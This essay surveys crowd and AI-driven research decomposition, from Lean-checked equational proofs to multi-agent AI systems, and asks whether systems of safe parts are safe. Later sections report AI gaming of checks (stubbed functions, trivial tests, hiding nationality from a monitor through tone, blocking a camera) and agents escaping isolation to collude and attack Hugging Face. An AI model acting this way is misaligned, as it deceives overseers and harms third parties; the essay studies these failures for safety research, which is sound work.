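The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky began to worry about unnoticed errors in proofs after he confirmed a mistake in one of his own papers. He says in Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* that readers hardly ever check the details of a technical argument if it comes from a trusted author and looks like others known to be correct. One alternative is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every deduction, so readers have to trust the kernel but not the person who wrote the proof.

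*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how over 50 people, many of whom didn't know one another, used the proof assistant Lean to work on a large set of open questions. Tao launched the project in September 2024. The questions were about laws for operations that combine two things into one, such as the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, where ◇ can stand for any operation. There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ no more than four times. For every pair of laws, in each order, the project asked whether an operation that obeys the first must also obey the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions.

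A single counterexample is enough to show that one law doesn't imply another. For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*) = (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z*, because taking the average of two numbers obeys only the first. Averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1, but averaging the average of 0 and 0 with 4 gives 2. A computer search found 524 operations on sets of at most four elements that together disproved about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

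The participants answered all the questions by April 2025. The organisers proposed tasks, and software let only one person claim each. Contributors needed some abstract algebra but didn't have to understand anyone else's work, and some had no graduate training in mathematics. Many of their informal proofs contained serious errors, which they had to fix before Lean would accept the formal versions. A Polymath project relies on human moderators to review contributions, and Bolan and colleagues thought this could not have worked for millions of results.

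Lean directly checked 10,657 of the "yes" answers and 586,925 of the "no" answers. Ordinary programs worked out the rest of the 22 million from those. For instance, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Doing this inside Lean would have been possible but very slow. The programs are simple, but nobody formally verified them.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem matches what its author intended. If someone makes a mistake in a definition, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. People therefore had to review the definitions, the statements and the scripts that ran the checks. Bolan and colleagues compare the project's maintainers to the senior scientists in a large experiment, because the maintainers had to understand the whole project and a reasonable amount of the detail. All the contributors had to trust the maintainers, though they didn't have to trust one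 another. The project had too few maintainers at the start, which led to some poor design choices that were hard to undo.

The questions varied greatly in difficulty. Perhaps two dozen each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and the final proof required over 4,000 lines of Lean, written by several people. The project also asked the same questions about finite sets only, and one of these and its mirror image were still unanswered in December 2025.

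Law 1689, *x* = (*y* ◇ *x*) ◇ ((*x* ◇ *z*) ◇ *z*), is the best candidate in these cases for an insight that no worker understood. Only a set with a single element can obey it, but every known proof of this came from a computer search. The participants later rewrote one of the proofs so that people could read it. Yudkowsky had conceded that this kind of result might be possible in formal mathematics. A similar project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, analysed about 180 million simple computing machines and used another proof assistant to confirm that, of those that eventually stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps.

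For one law, Bolan and colleagues developed a sophisticated theory to settle some questions, and later found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. If they had found the counterexamples first, nobody would have developed the theory. They suspect that using automatic provers early made them miss other interesting arguments in the same way.

### Where the ideas came from

These cases mostly suggest that many people can together carry out, and often check, a project whose organising idea comes from one person or a few. The clearest counterexample is probably the first Polymath project. The mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help find an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is related to noughts and crosses in many dimensions. The only proof known at the time used difficult methods from another area of mathematics. Dozens of mathematicians contributed,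 and after six weeks they had a convincing outline of a new proof.

The participants in Polymath8 also had at least one good idea as a group. They were trying to improve a version of Maynard's result that assumes an unproved conjecture, which required a certain measure of efficiency to exceed 2. They raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. After several weeks, they stumbled on a trick that raised it to 2.018, although they had to assume a stronger conjecture. In the Equational Theories Project, nobody specified the methods in advance, and a later contributor introduced a useful theory that the original participants didn't know.

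These examples show that an important idea doesn't have to come from one person working alone, but the people involved could see more than their own piece. Kowalski thought that Polymath projects felt much like an ordinary collaboration, except that anyone could join. Several other Polymath projects started well but stalled when participants couldn't get past obstacles to their initial ideas.

The number of people an idea seems to come from also depends on where the story starts. Zhang combined other people's methods, and Wiles needed the work of Frey and Ribet. Viewed over several decades, the classification of finite simple groups looks a lot like Christiano's relay, with people who never worked together building on one another's written results. This is encouraging for factored cognition, but each mathematician had spent years learning the subject and could spend years more on a single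 step.

The same is true of contributions that look tiny. Tao recalled that in the early days of Polymath8, ten minutes' work could be enough to lower the record a little. That is less time than Ought gave the workers in its thought experiment, but Tao drew on a whole career in mathematics. The people most like the ignorant workers in the thought experiment were de Prony's adders and the women with calculators at Los Alamos, who did arithmetic that somebody else had planned.

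The cases are also a biased sample. Tao's group chose the equational questions partly because they suited a crowd, and Sutherland thought Polymath8 had unusual advantages, including a clear measure of progress, nearly independent subproblems and a leader who could understand the whole project. Other biases exaggerate what individuals achieve alone. Few popular books describe mathematicians who spend years alone on a famous problem and fail, and people who recount a discovery tend to credit one person with ideas that several people shared.

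## How AI systems produced research results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems proved theorems, rewrote a big program and ran experiments, work that resembles the large human projects. Some developers have explained in detail how they organized this work, while others have released little more than the results. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models and decide what to publish about them.

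### Proofs made of lemmas

Formal proof is probably the easiest kind of research to divide, because Lean can check each piece as soon as a worker finishes it. A system can state the main steps of a proof as lemmas, without proving them, and check with Lean that the lemmas imply the theorem. It can then try to prove each lemma separately, and split any that are still too hard.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a prover. A large general-purpose model split theorems into subgoals, and a much smaller model tried to prove each subgoal. DeepSeek used the completed proofs to train a model that writes whole proofs itself. As in the training scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the split served mainly to produce training data.

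Apple's *Hilbert* (2025) still splits problems when it is in use. A general-purpose model plans the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a specialised prover writes the formal pieces. DeepSeek's prover failed to solve one problem in 8,196 attempts, but Hilbert solved it with one round of splitting and a prover about a twentieth of the size. In the problem, *n* is a positive whole number and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/*n* is also a whole number. One lemma combines the fractions into (41*n* + 42)/(42*n*), and another shows that the sum must be 1, so *n* is 42.

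A good school student could solve this problem in a few minutes, so it is weak evidence about problems that need deep ideas. It is also a single example that Hilbert's developers chose. But a much smaller worker did succeed where a larger one had failed, because a planner gave it the right subtasks.

### A coordinator and its reviewers

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system organized much more like a research group. A mathematician discusses the problem with a coordinator agent until they agree on a question and some goals. The coordinator then starts a "workstream" for each goal. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof.

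An agent can't mark code as finished until the code passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts it. A workstream isn't complete until every reviewer has approved its report. If the agents get stuck, the system records what failed and asks the mathematician for help.

Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. You can describe a group by choosing some basic operations and listing the rules they obey. For example, if there is one basic operation and the only rule is that doing it three times changes nothing, the group has three members. Without that rule, it would be infinite. The problem is whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one rule would make the group infinite.

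One workstream tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. An agent searched by computer for descriptions that lacked the property and found two, but this didn't settle the question because the same group can have many descriptions. While the workstream's coordinator was discussing its report with the reviewers, one of them spotted a way to prove that the answer is yes, and the coordinator switched to writing this up. A reviewer then found a gap in the proof, but Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever and saw how to fill the gap.

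The main idea came from a reviewer agent, whose subtask was to look for faults. Harth worried that helpers would send back only the answer to the question they were given, but this reviewer could discuss the whole report with the coordinator, so it was able to pass the idea on. Lackenby, who supplied the missing step, thought the system works best for someone who already knows the area.

Like Harth, Zheng and colleagues say it is often impossible to plan the tasks in advance, because finding the right sequence of steps amounts to solving the problem. They also find that models are far worse than people at judging what to do next when an unexpected difficulty comes up.

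Their reviewers also have a weakness that resembles obfuscated arguments. An agent that can't repair a flawed proof may keep revising it until the reviewers can no longer find the flaw. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare. At other times the agents never agree, and the proof gets worse with each round of revisions.

### Two scores on FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark. A mathematician who contributed problems to Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each problem had to be one a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had solved 19%.

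Dividing the work accounts for only part of the improvement from 19% to 48%. Epoch's usual set-up lets a model run code but strictly limits its tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, including literature search, and could work for up to 48 hours per problem with no token limit. On a different set of problems, its developers found that some of its advantage came from looking up the exact statements of theorems and from writing longer programs. A single agent with the same tools and budget might have achieved much of the same improvement.

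OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. This does not establish that one strong model beats a team of weaker ones, because older scores may be too low. In June, Epoch updated the benchmark to address errors in 42% of its problems, reducing Tier 4 to 43 problems. Before the update, a system that correctly solved a problem with a wrong official answer got no credit.

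The two systems also used different models and were tested about four months apart. Finding out which organization is better would require running Astra alone and in a team on the same problems with the same budget. The score alone doesn't show whether Astra worked in a single long run or delegated to helpers.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's best-known mathematical result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow the speed of a fluid that starts out smooth to grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can grow this way, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

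OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than Astra. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, sent 2.7 million messages and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Its agents could have done as much as 880,000 hours of work, more than the 250,000 hours supplied by the million people in the third level of Ought's thought experiment. But OpenAI's agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and talk to one another, so they were much less isolated than Ought's workers.

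OpenAI doesn't say how the agents within a group divided the work, whether any of them acted as planner, or how much each one knew about the rest. It says more about what people did:

- They chose the problems and gave different versions of each to separate groups, so that some groups tried to prove smoothness and others to disprove it.
- They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
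- After that success, they moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the new proof.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups.

The group that succeeded had received some of these insights. According to OpenAI, the mathematics in them came from the agents' own results, but people decided where to put the effort and when to share ideas. Those decisions are a substantial part of the planner's job.

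It is also unclear how much of the decisive idea was new. Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the approach the agents used. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI said it started after hearing a rumor, but that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. It could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped train its models. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the agents were extending an approach that people had invented, much as Zhang did in his work on gaps between primes.

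GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Passing Lean's check is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved. On the morning of 9 September, a day after the announcement, The Rundown AI noted that neither independent acceptance of the proof nor recognition by the Clay Institute had been established.

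OpenAI has released many other proofs. Around the end of July 2026, it published solutions to ten problems on which the main results hadn't improved for at least a decade, and said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

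Nobody can work out the model's success rate without knowing how many problems it attempted. To learn anything about decomposition from the 722 manuscripts, you would also need to know whether one run or thousands of agents produced each one.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, was written mostly in the programming language Zig until 2026. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

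Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the decisions as a guide. Other agents went through the code to determine when the program should free each piece of memory, and recorded their conclusions in a table. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

The translation used about 50 automated workflows and ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece, one agent wrote the new code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. In one case they noticed that the new code freed a block of memory after handing it to a library that would also free it later. Another agent applied the corrections. When the finished code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the list of errors became the next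 set of subtasks.

Many subtasks went wrong at first because of how Sumner's workflows defined them. When he wanted the code to compile, agents got it to compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Others kept undoing one another's work because they shared one copy of the files. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and when he saw a problem like this, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

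Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make over a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. The new version passed all of them on every platform before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known faults. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but mean different things. In another case, the translation used 64 as a placeholder until a later stage could supply the right value. The placeholder stayed, which greatly lowered the number of file names Bun could store, and large projects hit the limit.

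The coordination was impressive, but the workers had an unusually complete plan. The old program already determined what each new file should do, even more precisely than the written descriptions in Aghayi and LaToza's experiment, so nobody had to work out what Bun should be.

### Research with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on research that requires new methods but has a clear measure of success. The researchers, two of them from Anthropic and its fellows program, chose ten faults that AI models can have, such as sycophancy, which means going along with a user's mistaken belief. The agents had to find ways to train each fault out of small models without making the models less capable.

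Four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes, received a score, and posted the result in a shared forum. Each agent started every new attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had tried before. The agents read the forum and chose their own subtasks, without a planner to assign them.

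The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Sharing results seems to have helped. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it, though each condition was run only once.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. Each person had up to eight hours but couldn't test an idea and revise it. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults that people worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

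Agents given a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is compatible with Harth's claim that choosing the question is most of the work, because people had already chosen the faults, written the benchmarks and set the rules. The agents also had plenty of literature to follow. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same approach from an earlier paper. The agents could also tell from the benchmarks when a method was partly right, as with the clicks of Simon's faulty safe.

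Much safety research has no score like this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many safety research tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such tasks.

### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. They gave Opus 4.8 the main questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent had six days for each, $3,000 for model calls and access to powerful computers, and it could hand work to subagents. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

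The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was how the agents chose what to do next. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other had to find a way to detect when a model's data has changed in character. It dropped six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had time to do so and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

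Checking the pieces worked fairly well. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. A planner must be able to tell which criticisms mean the project should change direction.

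The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. These results aren't evidence against decomposition in particular, because the main agent knew the whole question and still planned badly.

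OpenAI's own figures on its staff's use of agents are consistent with this. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Most of the agents' work was coding, running evaluations and fixing technical problems, and only a small part was high-level planning.

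The company's charts of success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI, so the real rates may be lower. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. People still mostly do that part of the work.

### Strong workers

Almost all of these systems used some of the most capable models available as their workers. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents ran on a model better than any it had released. Their success shows that AI systems can divide the labour of a large project, but not that weaker workers would be enough. Anyone who relies on weak workers for safety needs to know whether they would be.

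A strong worker model can make up for a poor plan. If the instructions for translating a file leave something out, a model that is proficient in both languages can often infer what the planner meant. A weaker model might need the planner to state it or to split the file into smaller pieces. So the workers may have done part of the planning in these projects without anyone recording it.

Many of the workers could also search the internet or read other agents' results, and some kept notes for days, so they weren't ignorant of the larger task. Their developers therefore relied mostly on checking the work with Lean, test suites, benchmarks and reviewers. These results are some evidence about whether people can check the pieces, but very little about whether workers who know nothing of the larger task can do research.

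Chen and colleagues tried using a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored 65% on a test of its behaviour after training on that data. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the early version of Opus, scoring 156 on Epoch's index of general capability compared with 158.

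The best evidence that limited workers can succeed still comes from tasks with a good plan and a reliable check, such as Hilbert's lemmas and the Towers of Hanoi. Repeating the Bun translation with small models as workers would be a harder test, and it is feasible because the original program, the translation guide and the tests all exist. It would show how much more detailed the instructions would have to be. If the small models succeeded only after a strong model or a person had divided each file into hundreds of exact steps, most of the difficulty would have moved to the planning.

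## Whether a system of safe pieces is itself safe

Even if small models could do the Bun translation and people could check every piece of their work, Yudkowsky's 2018 argument implies that you would need a further reason to trust the whole system. One possible reason is that advanced AI may consist of many limited services, none of which has a large goal. Another is that developers may be able to train AI systems without giving them an incentive to pursue a large goal.

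### Services instead of one agent

Much early writing about superintelligence imagined a single agent with goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead expected "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or diagnosing a disease.

Drexler argues in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop talk, that AI research and development is a collection of tasks, and that AI can gradually automate them. Eventually people could order a new service for almost any job, and an automated process would build it. Together, these services could do whatever people want from a general AI, without any single service having to be general. Drexler describes agents as one class of product that provides services, in a sentence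 quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*. He didn't think progress depended on them.

If Drexler was right, people could use superhuman abilities without any AI that pursues one goal for years. But a bounded service may still be large, such as one that designs drugs, which might run for months and work in ways that nobody understands. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) similarly argues that Drexler's services have clear roles on a large scale, but that developers optimize each one for its results. Drexler's proposal limits what each service is for but doesn't require its work to consist of steps that people can check.

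Richard Ngo replied within days of the talk. According to a summary of his *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he broadly agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did. But he thought Drexler underestimated how much the services would come to resemble a single goal-directed agent. He also thought Drexler might be right about the first stage of AI development but less right about the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

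In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen had already given an economic reason to expect agents. An AI that only advises has to wait for a person to act on its advice, so a competitor whose AI acts on its own will be faster. Branwen also argued that an agent can become more intelligent, because it can choose what data to learn from and how to use its computing time.

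Ought describes how the same pressure could undo a system that people had divided into parts. Suppose one model turns questions into web searches, another extracts relevant passages, and a third summarizes them. Each has learned its job from human examples. The developers then notice that training the first model on users' ratings instead produces final answers that users prefer. That model now only has to write searches that lead to popular answers, even if a person wouldn't recognise the searches as sensible. If the developers do this to all three models, the answers may improve again, but nobody can judge any of the models on its own. Ought thought that training a whole system on a single measure could almost always improve it by that measure. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems and later replaced them with networks trained end to end.

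This can be hard to detect from the outside. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess. One of its three parts looks like a model of how the game develops. But DeepMind trained all the parts together to win, so that part needn't represent the game in a way people can understand.

The agents that translated Bun fit Drexler's picture in one respect, since each had a narrow job. But they were all copies of Claude, and any of them could have done the others' work. Unlike a program that can only translate, a general model in a translator's role is limited by its instructions and by what the developers let it access, and both of those limits can fail.

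### Rewarding sensible steps

Ought proposed supervising an AI's process instead of its outcomes. Supervising outcomes means adjusting a system according to how well things turn out. Supervising the process means judging whether each step is the right thing to do, given the reasons for it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. They had no earlier launches of the telescope to learn from.

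Another of Ought's examples is deciding whether to take iron supplements. You could first make the question precise, then search for studies. For each study, you would ask whether it tested people like you, whether it was a randomized trial, and whether it had serious flaws, then summarize the studies that passed. Someone can check each step without knowing whether iron would help you.

Ought saw two advantages in this. It works for questions whose outcomes take decades to appear, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, and it leaves no outcome measure for the AI to cheat on. The hard part is reducing a long task to short steps that each make sense on their own, which is factored cognition again. Ought pointed out that splitting the task is itself a subtask, so people could supervise the planner in the same way as the workers.

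Some evidence suggests that judging solutions step by step works in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained to judge individual steps was much more reliable at recognising good solutions than one trained on final answers. OpenAI didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

Judging each step isn't enough, though, if the AI also learns from what happens later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this in Google DeepMind experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step hack takes at least two steps to get the reward, and the first may look harmless to anyone who checks it.

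Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an AI to choose each action *aᵢ* so as to maximize

*rᵢ* + the expected value of (*rᵢ*₊₁ + *rᵢ*₊₂ + … + *r_T*),

where *rᵢ* is the immediate reward and the rest are the rewards for all later steps. The AI therefore learns to prepare for later rewards, including undeserved ones. Farquhar and colleagues replace everything after the first term:

*rᵢ* + *A*(*aᵢ*)

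*A* is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An AI trained with MONA can carry out long plans, but it only learns the ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

This removes the AI's incentive to influence later states and rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI still has a reason to influence the overseer's judgment of its current step, for example by making a bad action sound good.

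### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, giving both the same rewards for each step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct but not on whether they covered the problem. One problem was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. A model could write ten correct tests that all use such triangles, then pass them with a program that always answers "yes". Models trained in the ordinary way learned tricks like this. They earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it would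 have room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the rewritten version. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. In one example, a Welsh applicant earned $355 more than she spent in a year, and the model praised her low debts. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and kept her finances the same, the model warned that she had very little disposable income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never found any. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored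 about as well as possible without that information.

The third environment was a 4 × 4 grid in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but a program that first blocked the camera with another box could push in two boxes and score twice. Each box earned 1 point and each move deducted 0.01, so the penalty for using all 50 moves was only half a point, and a program that planned to the end of the game could score more by cheating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural network, using data released by Farquhar and colleagues. The network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and 0% with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of games.

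These results are clear, but the environments are small. The language model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three environments so that cheating would earn more reward. They also tried a fourth environment, closer to a system of many workers, in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes signalled their limits to each other through the size of their opening bids, but they never settled on it. They ended up bidding the same way under ordinary training and under MONA, so it remains unclear whether MONA prevents separate agents from cooperating when they shouldn't.

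### The price of foresight

MONA is only as good as the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, a move by AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored AlphaGo's moves by foresight would probably have given this one a low score, so a program trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

MONA can still produce an AI that outperforms its overseer. Suppose the overseer scores each action by how well an expert would do if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI that picks the highest-scoring action at every step does at least as well as the expert. But they expect ordinary training to earn more reward than MONA in most cases, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems. They developed it for future systems whose mistakes people might not be able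 to notice or undo.

This drawback matters a great deal for transformative work, because the value of a decisive idea is often hard to see in advance. If the overseer can't see why a strange new concept would help, MONA gives the AI no reward for proposing it. Christiano's fallback of searching through many ideas may avoid some of this problem, because the overseer can approve of a broad search without approving of every idea in it.

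Farquhar and colleagues warn that giving the overseer help can bring the problem back. When they judged each loan summary by running the decision step with a fixed copy of the model, the summaries again started to reveal nationality through their tone, and the fixed copy responded to it even though it wasn't being trained. Asking a prediction market which summaries will do well could have the same effect. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that something was wrong. An overseer with a large tree of helpers would have to ask them whether a step is a good idea rather than whether it will score well.

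Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with one that had learned from examples. In his best run, the program never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. He ran most configurations only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that a program that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. His result therefore shows how much a poor overseer can hurt performance, but is little evidence of whether MONA stays safe with one.

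Farquhar and colleagues also warn that MONA doesn't stop a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. The remedy is to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and too small to do serious damage before someone looks at it. Even then, an AI may behave badly for reasons other than its reward, such as goals it picked up earlier in training.

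### When only the planner has a goal

A planner may pursue a goal that none of the workers has. A research planner needs both capability and knowledge to do its job, so it can't be made safe by limiting either, and somebody has to check its choices.

One way to do this is Ought's suggestion of supervising the split like any other step. A person could ask the planner to explain why each subtask is worth doing, and reject subtasks that have no clear connection to the question. This would catch a planner that asked for something irrelevant. It would be less useful against a planner that had several reasonable ways to proceed and always chose the one that suited a goal of its own, since each choice would have a good explanation.

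MONA might help with this if developers used it to train the planner. Ordinary training would reward the planner for the project's outcome, so it would learn to choose whatever subtasks led to a high final score. With MONA, it would learn to choose the subtasks that the overseer expected to help. Nobody appears to have tried this on a planner with many workers.

A human planner avoids these difficulties but is slow. A person who takes a minute to approve each subtask in a tree of a million would need over eight years of working time. The person could write only the top level of the tree, as Sumner did when he designed his workflows, and leave the rest to models, but those models would then be planners too.

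### When workers know more than they should

A worker that is safe because it lacks certain information stops being safe when it gets that information. The loan experiment shows that the information can arrive in a message the worker is supposed to receive. The second step received only the rewritten application, and the monitor flagged nothing in it, but the choice of words conveyed the information.

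That experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is weak by 2026 standards, so relying on weak workers may not prevent this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still passed the information on through its tone, so the monitor's penalty for openness was not why it hid the nationality. The researchers think the model tended to avoid the subject before they started training it.

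A much larger failure of isolation occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models communicated through unauthorized channels and got into Hugging Face's systems.

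METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also say their data left out a small fraction of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted in it.

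The incident is a weak test of factored cognition. The agents were capable, worked on long tasks and could use tools. According to OpenAI, they also had reduced safeguards. An OpenAI technical report on the incident describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Nobody approved each message before another agent read it. A worker who had 15 minutes and no tools, and who wrote one short answer that somebody checked, would have far fewer opportunities to do anything similar.

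Still, some of METR's findings would matter for a tree of small workers. Only a small minority of the agents took part, but that was enough. If each of a million workers had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a way around its isolation, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. That worker could then tell others if it found a way to reach them. Workers that are copies of one model might also find the same way around their isolation at the same time.

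The agents achieved things together that METR believes they could not have achieved alone. Testing a single agent would therefore have underestimated the group, which is a problem for anyone who relies on each worker being weak. OpenAI had started the agents as separate workers, but one became a planner that OpenAI hadn't appointed and began assigning work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with it.

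Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Impossible subtasks seem likely to be common in research, since a planner who doesn't know the answer will sometimes ask for a proof of something false. If training rewards workers only for completing their subtasks, those with impossible ones can succeed only by cheating. Workers should be able to report that a subtask can't be done, and training should reward a well-supported report as much as a solution.

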